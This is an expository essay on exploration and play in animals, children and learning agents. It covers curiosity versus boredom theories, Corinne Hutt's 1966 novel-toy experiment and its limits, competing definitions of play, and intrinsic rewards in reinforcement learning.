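# Investigation and play as two modes of exploration in animals, children and artificial agents

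## Two explanations of why animals explore

A young child who comes across an unfamiliar toy usually looks it over, handles it and tries its moving parts. After a while the child may start to play with it. Psychologists count the looking and handling as exploration, meaning behaviour that changes what an animal or person perceives without serving an immediate need such as food or safety. Investigation is exploration of one particular thing to learn what it is or does. Play is varied or repeated activity with something already familiar, for its own sake. In 1966 the psychologist Corinne Hutt argued that investigation and play differ in kind and have different motives. She was joining a debate among students of animal behaviour about the more basic question of why animals explore at all.

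Exploration fitted poorly with the psychology of the 1930s and 1940s. Most theorists held that behaviour serves bodily needs, either directly or through learned associations with them. Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, described this view as treating the organism like a car whose engine is separate from its steering. "Drives" such as hunger, thirst, pain and sex supplied the power, learned habits steered, and an animal without a pressing need stayed more or less idle.

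The psychologist Daniel Berlyne gathered cases of exploration that the existing list of drives did not easily explain in a 1966 article for *Science*. Berlyne (1970), in *Curiosidad y exploracion*, the Spanish translation of that article, describes hungry rats that examine something new before they eat. Butler's encyclopedia article *Stimulation Drives* reports that rats will cross an electrified grid to reach compartments that contain no food, and that infant monkeys handle objects within days of birth, when they have had little chance to learn that objects lead to food. Some psychologists responded by adding drives for exploring or for manipulating things. Hebb accepted that some such addition was necessary but warned against adding too many. Naming a drive also does not explain when the behaviour will start or stop, and the experiments seemed to conflict on that point.

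### The monkeys that went on looking

In most experiments, interest in a new thing fades. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov found that a dog turns its eyes, head and body towards anything unexpected, and that the response dies away when the same event recurs at short intervals. A rat is less likely to approach and sniff an object it met a few minutes ago than one it has never seen. When a rat returns to a once-new place after some time away, it explores again, though less on each successive day. Berlyne found much the same in people when he showed them two drawings of animals side by side, ten times for ten seconds each. One drawing stayed the same while the other changed, and viewers spent less and less time looking at the unchanged one.

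Harry Harlow, Robert Butler and their colleagues at the University of Wisconsin found, by contrast, that rhesus monkeys would hold open a spring-loaded door for several hours a day, day after day, to view a lively scene, and that the sight of other monkeys always interested them. Berlyne mentions monkeys that worked for up to 19 hours on end to open a door and see into the next room. Monkeys also learned to tell red screw eyes from green ones when the only reward was to pull out a red one and hold it for several seconds, and in other tests they kept manipulating devices throughout a ten-hour session. Harlow concluded that manipulation sustains itself.

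Species alone cannot explain the difference. According to Butler, monkeys soon tire of a new object, just as rats, chimpanzees and young children do, and start handling again when given a different one.

### Curiosity or boredom

There were two competing theories to explain these results. In the curiosity theory, a new or puzzling thing makes the animal uncertain, which is unpleasant, and the animal explores the thing to remove the uncertainty. In the boredom theory, the animal has too little stimulation and explores to get more from any source.

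The curiosity theory easily explains why interest fades, since an animal that already knows something has no uncertainty left to remove. Berlyne also had evidence, still preliminary in 1966, that people value the missing information itself. When his subjects pressed a key to replace a blurred picture, a sharp version of the same picture was more rewarding than a sharp picture of something else. The reward seemed greatest at a moderate degree of blur, where a viewer can form many competing guesses. In other experiments he showed people quotations with the names of possible authors, and beside each name the number of schoolteachers, out of a hundred, who had supposedly picked that author. People were more curious with three candidates than with two, and when the votes were spread more evenly. Either change makes the answer harder to guess and increases the uncertainty as measured in information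 theory, the mathematics of communication.

The boredom theory explains the caged monkeys' behavior better, and Butler preferred it. In one experiment, monkeys spent two, four or eight hours in an empty lit box before they could open a small door onto the monkey colony. The longer they were confined, the more often they opened it. Monkeys in the dark pressed a lever for a flash of light, which offers very little to learn, and pressed more after longer darkness. Rats that controlled the lighting of their own cages gave themselves nearly the same amount of light every day, much as an animal regulates its food. Butler's objection to the curiosity theory was that an animal may attend to something new without wanting to learn about it, and may learn only as a by-product.

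Evidence from people supports the same conclusion. Hebb describes an experiment by W. H. Bexton, W. Heron and T. H. Scott, who paid Canadian students $20 a day, far more than they could otherwise earn, to see nothing, hear and touch very little, and do nothing. The students were content for perhaps four to eight hours and then wanted stimulation of almost any kind. Some were offered a recorded talk on the dangers of alcohol, written for six-year-olds, and a student might ask for it 15 to 20 times in 30 hours. Students who asked that often already knew what the talk said, so they were not asking in order to learn its contents. Others kept asking for an old stock-market report. One student who needed money left the experiment for hard labour at $7 or $8 a day.

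### Arousal

Theorists on both sides relied on the concept of arousal, an organism's level of activation, which ranges from drowsiness to high excitement. Researchers measured it through the brain's electrical activity, skin conductance, muscle tension, breathing and pupil width. Berlyne's group found that the brief change in skin conductance after a picture is shown gets smaller when the picture is repeated, while surprising or complex pictures produce a stronger reaction. Novelty therefore raises arousal and familiarity lets it subside, as the curiosity theory requires.

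Hebb tied arousal to a system in the brain stem. Signals from the senses reach the cortex by a fast, direct route that carries specific information, and by a slow, diffuse route that carries none but keeps the cortex active enough to respond. He argued that behaviour is most effective at a middle level of this background activity. An animal below that level tends to repeat whatever increases its stimulation, while one well above it tends to repeat whatever reduces it. This account covers both boredom and the way people enjoy a mild risk or a difficult puzzle but flee from a serious threat.

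An accident in Berlyne's laboratory put the idea to a test. Some of his rats had to live beside a room full of noisy counting machines, while others lived somewhere quiet. In the experiment, pressing a bar made the light brighten or a buzzer sound for one second, and the rats had already grown used to one of these events during half-hour sessions without the bars. Rats from the quiet room pressed more for the novel event. Rats from the noisy place pressed more for the familiar one. Berlyne explained the reversal with three assumptions:

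- noise had left the rats more aroused;
- an event is most rewarding when it raises arousal by a moderate amount;
- an event raises arousal more if it is novel, and more again if the animal is already aroused.

So a novel buzzer was too much stimulation for a rat from the noisy place. Berlyne checked this by injecting rats with methamphetamine, a stimulant. In fifteen-minute training sessions, the drugged rats pressed an average of 9.0 times for a familiar change of light and 3.9 times for a novel one. Rats given only salt water pressed 4.8 and 11.7 times. An animal's appetite for novelty evidently depends on its own state as well as on the novel thing. Hebb thought a bored animal was under-aroused, but Hutt read Berlyne's 1960 book, *Conflict, Arousal and Curiosity*, as treating boredom as a state of high arousal, which the animal escapes by finding more to perceive.

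### Berlyne's two divisions

Berlyne argued that the two theories describe different behaviour. He called exploration "specific" when an animal lacks some piece of information, is uncomfortable without it, and turns to a source that can supply it. He used the word "curiosity" only for that discomfort. He called exploration "diversive" when an animal seeks stimulation with a suitable amount of novelty, surprise or variety, whatever its content or source.

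He gave each a biological rationale. The brain has to favour one response and hold back its competitors. When it lacks the information to choose, rival tendencies block one another, so the animal benefits from specific exploration, which can supply that information. Diversive exploration benefits an animal that has too little to deal with, because a nervous system copes best with a certain load and long monotony impairs it.

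Berlyne also divided curiosity into perceptual and epistemic kinds. Perceptual curiosity arises from contact with something novel, surprising, complex or ambiguous, and looking or sniffing can satisfy it. Epistemic curiosity, which he discussed in humans, is a wish for knowledge that a person can satisfy by asking, reading or thinking. He called properties such as novelty and surprise "collative" because detecting them means comparing one thing with another. According to *Computational Curiosity* (Wu, 2015), a survey for computer scientists, Berlyne considered a thing more novel the less often and the less recently an animal had met it, and the less it resembled things the animal had met.

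The best support for separating specific from diversive exploration came from experiments in which Berlyne and others showed people a simple and a complex figure, then asked which they wanted to see again. People who had seen the pair for a second or less tended to ask for the complex figure, while those who had seen it for three seconds or more tended to ask for the simpler one. Berlyne's interpretation was that a short glimpse leaves people curious, so they choose the figure they have not finished taking in, and that after a longer look they choose the one they find more pleasing.

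Berlyne doubted that diversive exploration was curiosity. It seemed to him "to be motivated by factors quite different from curiosity", as Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) quote from the English text in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*. They point out that other authors later called it curiosity. This has caused some confusion, and Wu, for instance, credits Berlyne with dividing curiosity into specific and diversive kinds. Questionnaire research by Litman and Spielberger, which Wu also cites, distinguished specific from diversive curiosity but found the two substantially correlated, so they may be less separate than Berlyne's scheme implies.

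### Bare cages

Berlyne classed the monkeys at their door as diversive explorers. Hutt came to a similar view by looking at how the animals were housed. She noticed that when exploration held steady or increased, the animals were generally in small, bare cages with nothing to attend to except their own bodies and the experimenter's object. In one study, monkeys increasingly handled and chewed a door that was the only variable thing in their surroundings. Rodents pressed a lever when the only result was the click of a switch. Children in an empty room fidgeted and gestured, and adults in isolation experiments whistled and talked to themselves. On this reading, the results are consistent because the experiments in which interest faded measured investigation, while those in which it persisted measured relief from monotony.

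Hutt compared separate experiments that differed in more than the cage. The study with two, four and eight hours in an empty box supports her more directly, because it varied the length of the monotony. Yet a colony of live monkeys is always changing, so a monkey at the door always had something new to see, and a defender of the curiosity theory could attribute part of the persistence to that. Content also mattered to the monkeys. When they could choose between two films of the same scene, they spent longer watching the one that was in focus, in colour, the right way up and at normal speed. An upside-down film changes just as much as an upright one, so an appetite for change alone does not explain the preference.

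### Learning agents and intrinsic reward

Computer scientists have faced the same question when building programs that learn. A learning agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action, observes the result and adjusts its later choices. In reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a number called a reward at each step, and it learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. The designer usually ties the reward to an outside task, such as scoring points in a game. This works badly when points are rare, because an agent that has never scored has no success to learn from.

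An intrinsic reward is a signal that the agent generates for itself, for example for learning something. The agent then learns from the sum

r = r_task + β · r_intrinsic

where β sets how much the intrinsic part counts. One simple choice for r_intrinsic is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has been in its present situation. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, one half on the fourth and one tenth on the hundredth, so the agent drifts towards places it has seldom been. Ady and colleagues credit ideas from the study of human curiosity with a simulated agent's record scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that researchers regard as especially hard to explore, and with a robot dog that shifted its attention to progressively harder situations.

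A counting bonus fades with exposure, much like a rat's interest in a new object, but it does not partly recover after an absence as the rat's interest does. It also has no equivalent of boredom. Each time an agent with only this bonus heard the stock-market report, it would have less reason to return to it, even in an empty room. To build in something like diversive exploration, a designer has to define a different quantity that stays high while experience is varied and drops when it becomes monotonous.

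## Hutt's experiment with a new toy

Hutt objected that the animals in the monkey experiments had nothing else to do. In her own experiment, each nursery-school child met the new toy in a room that also held five familiar toys, and was free to ignore it. She wanted to know how strongly novelty attracts a child and how quickly the attraction wears off, and a child with no alternative would have shown only a forced response.

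Hutt was born in Sri Lanka, took a psychology degree at Manchester and worked at the Park Hospital in Oxford and later at Keele University, according to Tricia David's profile in Nursery World, a British childcare magazine. Her paper appeared in Jewell and Loizos's *Play, exploration and territory in mammals* (1966), the proceedings of a November 1965 symposium of the Zoological Society of London. Much of the work she was responding to concerned animals, and it often did not distinguish exploration from play. W. I. Welker treated them as indistinguishable in chimpanzees. J. R. Hayes's study of how long children keep up play included both games with marbles and looking at pictures. Berlyne used a single label, "ludic behaviour", for anything without a clearly recognisable biological function, though he admitted that "mainly our ignorance" held the category together.

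### The box and the sessions

The new toy was a red metal box on four brass legs. On top was a lever ending in a blue wooden ball, which the child could move in four directions, and four counters recorded the movements. Hutt could cover the counters or leave them where the child could watch the numbers change. She could also set a bell to ring when the lever went one way horizontally, and a buzzer to sound when it went one way vertically. This gave her four versions of the toy, which she ranked from the least complex to the most:

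- a silent box with the counters covered;
- a silent box with the counters visible;
- a box with the bell and buzzer on and the counters covered;
- a box with the bell and buzzer on and the counters visible.

Hutt tested thirty children aged three to five in a small room at their school. Each child first had two sessions in the room with the five toys but no box because, as Hutt noted, young children will not readily explore a strange place on their own, though they will explore a strange object in a place they know. Six sessions with the box followed, 48 hours apart except where a weekend came between, and Hutt spread the weekends evenly over the sessions.

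Each session lasted ten minutes. The observer asked whether the child would like to play for a while as the observer finished some work, then sat in a corner and noted on a checklist every ten seconds what the child was doing. Afterwards the observer read the counters, which recorded how much the lever had moved.

### Less investigation, more handling

Most children looked at the box as soon as they came in, or went up to it, and often asked the observer what it was. They then felt it, or held the lever while looking it over, and finally worked the lever.

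With the silent box, interest fell from one session to the next, both in time spent and in lever movements. Hutt found that the fall was exponential. If M(t) is the number of lever movements in session t, then

M(t) = M₀ · e^(−kt), or equivalently ln M(t) = ln M₀ − kt

where M₀ sets the starting level and k is the rate at which interest fades. With k = 0.5, to take an invented value, each session would have about 61% as many movements as the one before. On a logarithmic scale the curve becomes a straight line, and Hutt found a significant downward slope for both silent versions. Children who could see the counters began with more movements, and their interest faded slightly more slowly.

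Her test had four degrees of freedom, the number left after fitting a straight line to six points, so it evidently used one average for each session. A group average can decline smoothly even if each child abandons the toy abruptly, some in the second session and some in the fourth. The curve that describes the group well may therefore not describe any individual child.

The bell and buzzer reversed the pattern. Children moved the lever more in each session through the fifth, and less after that. Visible counters strengthened the effect. If Hutt had relied on the counters alone, her results would have looked like those from the Wisconsin monkeys, whose interest did not fade.

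Hutt went back to the checklists and divided what the children did with the box into investigation and everything else. Investigation meant looking at the box, with or without touching or manipulating it. She argued that a child doing this was "learning the properties" of the box. Time spent investigating fell steadily from the first session to the sixth for both noisy versions (linear trend, F(1, 30) ≈ 17.8 and 15.4, p < 0.001). The other activities increased as investigation declined, and they evidently accounted for the extra lever movements.

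| Version of the box | Lever movements | Investigation | Play with the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, counters covered | Fell throughout | Fell | Almost none |
| Silent, counters visible | Began higher, fell slightly more slowly | Fell | Almost none |
| Bell and buzzer, counters covered | Rose until the fifth session, then fell | Fell | Rose, then fell by the sixth session |
| Bell and buzzer, counters visible | Same pattern, more marked | Fell | Rose, then fell by the sixth session |

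Some of the other activities were simple repetition, such as patting the lever over and over. Some children leaned on the lever so that the bell rang continuously while they looked round the room. Others worked the box into a game, running round with a toy truck and ringing the bell each time they passed. Hutt also listed cases in which a child used the box as a seat, a bridge or something to climb, and called these "transposition-of-function". She thought any observer would recognise all of this as play.

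Children hardly ever played with the silent box, and when they did, they always turned it into something else. Play with the noisy box was declining by the sixth session. Hutt suspected that such play rises and then falls, though she said she needed more results to demonstrate it.

Investigation falls from the start, while play begins near zero, rises and then falls. Combining all contact with the box into one measure would have hidden this difference, because the total can rise, fall or stay level depending on the toy. This is another reason why experiments that measured total handling had disagreed about whether interest fades.

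### How the children changed

Hutt also reported that a child investigating the box looked at it while handling it, with an expression of concentration. In a later, intermediate stage, the child kept handling the box while looking at other things, and the face relaxed. In play, the child's eyes and hands were often directed at different things, and Hutt thought the child's treatment of the box could almost be called "nonchalant".

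Once children began to investigate the toy, they usually did so vigorously, trying every part of it, and began to play only after apparently learning all there was to know. One boy, however, started a game after a fairly short investigation and never found the buzzer. Hutt also saw that when a child at play happened on a new property of the toy, another spell of investigation followed.

That return to investigation is some of the best evidence in the study. The child's behaviour changed when something unknown turned up, however many sessions had gone by. If children simply tired of investigating after a few sessions and turned to fun, a discovery in the middle of a game would make little difference. The boy is harder to explain, since he played while there was still something to find. Hutt's wording allows for him, because she said that play occurs when a child "feels he knows" the properties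 of the object, and a child can feel that mistakenly.

Hutt also recorded the children's other behaviour. Those with the silent box gestured more in later sessions, and yawned and stretched a good deal, which she took as boredom. Two of them were reluctant to come back for the fifth or sixth session. Children with the noisy box moved about the room more in each session, and kept moving even after they had tired of the box. On the whole, children turned to the adult most in the first and last sessions. She thought they wanted reassurance at first and, by the end, a new source of stimulation.

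### Two questions

Hutt concluded from these observations that the child's question changes from "what does this object do?" in investigation to "what can I do with this object?" in play. The study is best known for this contrast.

She called investigation "stimulus-referent" because the object governs it. A new object prompts it, and the object's features determine what the child does, so the child pushes a lever but rolls a ball. Investigation stops when there is nothing more to find. She called play "response-referent" because the child's own activity governs it. She quoted the anthropologist Margaret Mead, who had remarked that a child bouncing a ball or spinning a top is deprived by having to stop, not by losing the ball. By the same logic, the child with the truck was enjoying the running and ringing, and could presumably have used another object that made a noise.

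Hutt thought that investigation brings in information, whereas learning in play is largely incidental because play is repetitive and so "highly redundant". In information theory, a redundant signal is one that can mostly be predicted from what came before. A child who has rung the bell nineteen times learns almost nothing from the twentieth ring. Hutt added that play can prevent learning, as it did for one of the children, presumably the boy who missed the buzzer. She also cited the psychologist Paul Schiller's chimpanzee Don, who failed to learn to solve a problem with a stick because he was absorbed in a game of "weaving".

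Hutt also described play as more diverse and variable than investigation. This is compatible with play being repetitive if the two claims apply at different scales. A child does the same thing many times within one game, but over a session may pat the lever, lean on it, race past it and sit on the box. That is more variety than careful inspection requires, and the child already knows roughly what each action will produce.

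Hutt placed play low among an animal's motives, since fear, hunger, curiosity or almost any other drive can interrupt it. She thought investigation and play separate as a child grows, until the difference is plain in adults. Nearly everything is new to a baby, who has few memories to compare it with, so much of a baby's behaviour is probably investigation. But babies also repeat their actions constantly, as children do in play. Hutt left out make-believe and imitation because she thought they would also require an analysis of the children's language.

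### What the experiment can support

Thirty children is a small sample for four versions of a toy. If each child met only one version, each version had only seven or eight children, and one or two unusual children could shift an average considerably. The downward trend in investigation is large enough to be credible despite this, but, as Hutt recognised, the sample is too small to establish that play rises and falls in a regular curve.

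The observer's expectations could also have influenced what was counted as play. The observer sat in the room and could hear whether the box rang, and Hutt reported neither coding by someone unaware of the condition nor a check by a second observer. Omitting such precautions was normal in animal research, and remained so. *Minimizing Observer Bias in Behavioral Studies* (2012), a review of several hundred articles published between 1970 and 2010, found that fewer than 10% of those in five leading animal-behaviour journals reported either safeguard, compared with more than 80% in a journal of infant research. The lever counts required no judgement, so this bias could not have affected them, but the interpretation also depends on the division between investigation and play, which did require it.

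Hutt defined investigation as looking, or handling combined with looking, so a child who handled the box while looking elsewhere was not counted as investigating. Her finding that children looked away from the toy while handling it in play therefore follows partly from the definition. The change in facial expression, the return to investigation after a discovery and the games with other toys do not follow from it, so they are better evidence that something in the child had changed.

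The same rule may have misclassified some play with the visible counters. A child can enjoy a bell while running across the room but has to watch a counter to enjoy it, and watching counted as investigation. There cannot have been much of this play, however, because total handling of that box was falling.

The silent box is the part of Hutt's design that best tests whether investigation leads to play. There was less to learn about it, so the children presumably became familiar with it sooner. If familiarity were enough, they should have played with it first, but they left it alone. A child who knows what an object does still needs something worth doing with it, and a lever that produces nothing offers little. But the noisy box both held more to discover and let the child produce an effect at will, so Hutt's comparison cannot show which of these encouraged play.

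The experiment also cannot show whether the children with the silent box played less overall. Hutt charted their gesturing, moving about, exploring the room and looking at the adult, but not their play with the five familiar toys. A child who gave up on the silent box may have spent the rest of the session with the truck. Pisula and Pisula (2023) make a similar criticism of Hutt's method in *Back to Actual Behavior*, which argues for recording everything a child does. They argue that researchers who concentrated on what children did with the object probably lost a wide range of information about the children's other activities.

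Each child was also alone with an adult who was pretending to work. Rabinowitz (1975), in *The Effects of Toy Novelty and Social Interaction on the Exploratory Behavior*, found that preschool children spent more time with a novel toy and learned more about it when they were with another child of the same sex. The setting may therefore partly explain how quickly Hutt's children lost interest.

Later authors have often claimed more for the study than it showed. *Towards a Comprehensive View of Object-Oriented Play* (Wynberg, Boland and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on play with objects, cites it, with other work, for the view that exploration is "a necessary, albeit insufficient, condition for play". Hutt's results with the silent box support "insufficient". Her experiment did not show that exploration is necessary, because she watched children investigate and then play but never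 stopped any child from investigating first. According to *Exploring a Novel Object by Preschool Children*, later studies with versions of her toy found the usual order again, but this doesn't show that children have to follow it. The review also credits the 1966 study with showing that heart rate is lower in play, although the procedure Hutt described involved a checklist and four counters and included no way to measure heart rate.

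Hutt's own conclusion was more careful. She wrote that play, in its form, causes and functions, "often appears to be more similar to diversive exploration than specific exploration". This claims only a frequent resemblance, but she was less careful later. In a 1972 follow-up on nursery children's later creativity, she and Reena Bhavnani used "diversive exploration" and "play" as two names for the same behaviour. A table that Pisula and Pisula reproduce from another of her later publications gives diversive exploration the qualities she had first given to play, including an orientation towards the child's own responses, great variability and a low place among the motives.

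Hutt's 1966 results do not support treating play and diversive exploration as the same. The children with the silent box showed the clearest signs of boredom, and so came closest to Berlyne's diversive explorers. They looked for stimulation in their own gestures and from the adult in the corner, but unlike the other children, they hardly played with the box.

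## Telling investigation, diversive exploration and play apart

A child yawning beside Hutt's silent box and a child racing a truck past the noisy one both know the toy by now, and neither is trying to learn about it. This is probably why many authors treat diversive exploration and play as one thing. But the yawning child is still looking for something to do, which is diversive exploration, while the child with the truck is already playing.

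One way to keep the three notions apart is to ask what would satisfy the child, or any other agent.

- Investigation ends when the agent finds out what the thing in question is or does.
- Diversive exploration ends when the agent has enough stimulation, and any lively enough source will do.
- An answer would not end play, since the agent had no question, and a different amusement would only be a substitute for the activity itself.

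Investigation, diversive exploration and play can each occur without the other two. The students who kept asking for an old stock-market report wanted stimulation, but hardly anyone would say they were playing. A hungry rat that examines a new object before eating is neither bored nor at play. A child who ignores a cartoon to go on ringing a bell is choosing a game over stimulation.

Some authors widen "play" to include investigation. Wynberg and colleagues use "object-oriented play" for all exploring and handling of objects, as long as the child is absorbed, enjoys it, does it for its own sake and is free to change the rules. Under this definition, a child's first careful look at Hutt's box could count as play.

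### Motive, function and form

Definitions of play usually mix different kinds of criteria. Smith and Pellegrini (2013), in *Learning Through Play*, describe play as activity in which the process matters more than the result, the child is flexible, and the child often smiles or laughs. They contrast it with exploration, or focused investigation. Valuing process over result concerns the child's motive, while flexibility concerns the form of the behaviour. In a 1976 review, Weisler and McCall defined exploration as a fairly stereotyped examination that reduces uncertainty, which combines form with function. They defined play as relaxed, enjoyable behaviour controlled more by the organism than by the object. Such definitions work only when their criteria occur together, and Weisler and McCall doubted that behaviour divides so cleanly in practice.

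Investigation, diversive exploration and play differ in motive, which is uncertainty for the first, boredom for the second and enjoyment for the third. The most common test, whether the agent acts for the sake of the activity, does not separate them, because no outside reward drives any of them. These motives are hard to observe. Hughes (1981) looked for physiological signs of them in her doctoral thesis, *Motivation and function of play in early childhood*. She found that play and daydreaming had similar physiological correlates, which reflected lower arousal than exploration or problem-solving. This supports separating play from investigation, but it does not help much in separating play from diversive exploration. If Hebb was right that a bored animal is under-aroused, low arousal could mean that a child is bored or playing contentedly.

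Adults seem to rely more on what they can see than on motive when they judge whether a child is playing. Lillard's handbook chapter *The Development of Play* describes an experiment in which P. K. Smith and Vollstedt showed seventy adults video scenes of children. Half said whether each scene was play, and the other half rated the scenes on five features. The best predictors of a play judgement were that the child looked happy, behaved flexibly, and did something "nonliteral", meaning the action lacked its ordinary meaning. Acting for its own sake and caring more about means than ends were weaker predictors. Video may have removed some clues that an observer in the room would have. Enjoyment is not a reliable sign of play, though, since Lillard notes that children playing at scary monsters may show no pleasure.

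Function is what the behaviour gives the agent, such as information, stimulation or practice. An agent may get something it was not seeking, so a child who learns about a bell while playing with it was not necessarily investigating. Many functional definitions of play are also negative. In her 1966 paper *Exploration and Play in Children*, Hutt cited a review by Beach in which play differs from other behaviour in having no fairly immediate biological result. But inspecting a metal box at nursery school has no such result either, so this criterion does not separate play from investigation. *Are These Cats Playing?* quotes a positive definition, in which play is behaviour that develops, practises or maintains abilities and relationships by varying or recombining actions outside their usual setting. According to the same definition, it is "a matter of taste" whether to call something play when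 it meets only some of the conditions. *Children’s play differs from both exploring and exploiting* considers the possibility that some play aims at neither information nor reward.

Form is the easiest of the three to measure. Suppose an observer records a child's successive acts and works out how often each act follows the present one. If p_j is the probability that act j comes next, the uncertainty about the next act, in bits, is

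H = −Σ p_j log₂ p_j

A child who always pulls the lever after looking at it has H = 0 at that point. If four acts are equally likely to come next, H = 2 bits. If one has a probability of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, H is about 1.36 bits. A simple index of stereotypy is 1 − H/H_max, where H_max is the maximum possible value of H, here 2 bits. The index is 1 for a rigid sequence, 0 for a random one and about 0.32 in the last example.

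Hughes (1978), in *Sequential Analysis of Exploration and Play*, made measurements of this kind on sixteen preschool children. She gave each child a new toy, which the child explored at first and played with on later days. The sequences during exploration were highly constrained compared with those during play, and Hughes argued that this constraint had evolved. Her result agrees with Hutt's impression that play is more variable, but it describes averages, so it cannot classify a single episode. For example, Hutt counted patting the lever over and over as play, yet a child doing only that shows no variability (H = 0).

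The form of a behavior also doesn't show what the child has in mind. In Lillard's example, a child who puts a spoon to a toy duck's mouth may be pretending to feed the duck, or may only be showing where spoons go. An adult who jiggles a foot is repeating a movement for no apparent purpose beyond the sensation, as a baby does in sensorimotor play, but few people would call the foot-jiggling play.

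### Epistemic and ludic behaviour

Hutt revised her classification in 1979 and again in 1981. Rennie and McClafferty (1997), in *Young Children's Interaction with Science Exhibits*, explain that she divided young children's activity into epistemic behaviour, which concerns knowledge and information, and ludic behaviour, which is for self-amusement. Hutt gave Berlyne's word "ludic" a narrower meaning.

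Epistemic behaviour has a goal or an end product. New things encourage it, it takes concentration, and children dislike being interrupted during it. It includes problem-solving, exploration and "productive" activity, such as building something or learning to throw a hoop. Ludic behaviour includes symbolic or fantasy play and repetitive play. As in 1966, Hutt said it occurs when a child is relaxed and in familiar surroundings, and treated any new learning in it as accidental. She thought it mostly consolidates skills the child already has.

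This scheme covers the make-believe that Hutt had set aside in 1966, but it divides practice between epistemic and ludic behaviour. Throwing a hoop to get better at it counts as productive, epistemic behaviour, while throwing it for fun counts as ludic, though a child may improve either way. Anyone who identifies play by its function as practice will therefore draw the line elsewhere. Diversive exploration also has no heading of its own in the scheme as Rennie and McClafferty describe it. A bored child looking round an empty room is hard to place, because the child is not acquiring a skill or solving a problem and has not yet found any amusement.

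Rennie and McClafferty applied the scheme to children using a large museum exhibit that moved balls with conveyors, an elevator and ramps. One girl inspected all the parts carefully but hardly touched them, and later drew them in the right order with one mistake. Another girl of the same age repeatedly put balls on one conveyor, and her drawing showed very little of the exhibit. Hutt would have predicted this, but two girls are too few to show that the behaviour caused the learning, since the first might have been better at drawing or at understanding machines.

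The two classes can also overlap within one activity. The blog Museum Notes describes girls aged four and eight who came to an exhibit about doubling the size of objects, swept its cubes aside and built a house for a toy giraffe, a puppy and a bear. They had to work out how to make a window for the giraffe, a real building problem that Hutt would have classed as epistemic, but it arose only because they were pretending.

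### Burghardt's five criteria

Gordon Burghardt, who studies play in animals, including reptiles, took a different approach in his 2005 book *The Genesis of Animal Play*. Instead of dividing up everything a child does with an object, he set out five conditions for recognising play in any species. Miller (2017), in *Creating a common terminology for play behavior to increase cross-disciplinary research*, quotes them in full. In brief:

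- at least part of the behaviour does not contribute to the animal's current survival;
- the behaviour is spontaneous, voluntary, intentional, pleasurable, rewarding or done for its own sake;
- it differs from the serious version of the same behaviour, for example by being incomplete, exaggerated or awkward, or by having an unusual order or target;
- the animal repeats it, in a similar but not rigid form, during at least part of its development;
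- the animal begins it in a "relaxed field", meaning that it is fed, healthy and free from stress and from strong competing drives such as mating.

A behaviour must meet all five conditions, but according to *Defining and Recognizing Play*, it only has to meet each in one respect. For example, it can be voluntary without being pleasurable.

The condition that play must differ from serious behaviour best excludes investigation. A child who picks up a strange toy, turns it over and pulls its lever may do so freely, in safety and with no benefit to survival, but the child is inspecting the toy, not performing an altered version of inspection. Burghardt's list is less useful for identifying diversive exploration, because behaviour that fails one of the conditions could be almost anything. It is also unclear whether a monkey in a bare cage is in a relaxed field. It is fed and safe from predators,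 but monotony may itself be a form of stress.

Lillard considers Burghardt's list the most useful so far, but she rejects the relaxed field as a condition for human play. Children in concentration camps played make-believe, and researchers have seen children pretend more under stress than at other times. The condition also conflicts with Piaget's observations of children re-enacting painful experiences to come to terms with them.

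Specialists do not share a definition of play. Miller collected definitions from sixteen experts at a 2016 workshop, about half of whom studied people and half other animals. He found seventeen characteristics, none of which appeared in every definition. The most common, that play is rewarding or pleasurable, appeared in eleven. No researcher on human play mentioned that play is exaggerated or incomplete, and no researcher on other animals mentioned that it is nonliteral. Four of the sixteen experts submitted Burghardt's criteria, which accounts for part of the agreement Miller found.

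The psychologist Wohlwill, writing in 1984, was wary of how broad the word "play" is. He thought people link exploration with play because they do both without an outside reward, but play covers activities as different as climbing on a jungle gym, building a castle from blocks and acting out a trip into space. On that view, a boundary between exploration and play that suits a child alone with a new toy may not suit other kinds of play.

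### Four hard cases

The criteria usually give the same classification when a child meets a new toy, but they do so less often when a bored person flicks through television channels, a toddler keeps dropping a spoon, a scientist tinkers without a hypothesis, or a child uses a banana as a telephone.

| Case | Motive | Function | Form | Burghardt | Hutt's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flicking through channels | Boredom | Stimulation | Fixed routine, loose attention | Doubtful | No clear place |
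| Dropping the spoon | Enjoyment, or uncertainty about the parent | Practice, or information about the parent | Fixed routine, often relaxed | Play, if the drops vary | Ludic, if the child is not trying to find anything out |
| Tinkering | Enjoyment and curiosity | Information, perhaps practice | Varied sequence, focused attention | Doubtful | Some of each |
| Banana telephone | Enjoyment | Disputed | Relaxed, altered version of a phone call | Play | Ludic |

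A bored viewer flicking through television channels is a clear example of diversive exploration. She does not want to know what is on channel 14, and nearly anything diverting would do. If she were looking for the football, she would be investigating, though her thumb would move in the same way. Her routine of pressing and glancing is as constrained as an inspection, but her attention is less focused. Burghardt's conditions for play are hard to apply here. She acts voluntarily, repeatedly and in comfort, but it is debatable whether flicking is an incomplete version of searching for a programme or just an ordinary way to relieve boredom. Hutt's questions do not fit either, because the viewer is asking neither what the remote control does nor what she could do with it. Anyone who recognises only investigation and play therefore has to force this case into one of them.

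**Spoon.** After nineteen drops, the toddler can have little left to learn about falling spoons, but could still be investigating the parent, who may pick the spoon up, laugh or lose patience. If the toddler laughs, looks around and drops it in the same way each time, repetitive play is the better description. However, the sequence is then completely predictable, so a measure of form like Hughes's would classify it as exploration. Burghardt's requirement that play should not be rigidly stereotyped also counts against calling it play, unless the child varies the drops a little.

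Children can vary their actions both when they investigate and when they play, so variation alone doesn't distinguish the two. The psychologist Jean Piaget described a stage at about 12 to 18 months when children experiment with their actions, which, as Wynberg and colleagues explain, he called "tertiary circular reactions". A toddler who drops a spoon from different heights seems to be experimenting in this way. At twelve months, Piaget's daughter Jacqueline hit her bathwater in different ways to make different sounds. The form of her actions fit both experiment and play, so Piaget relied on her attitude to judge that she was playing.

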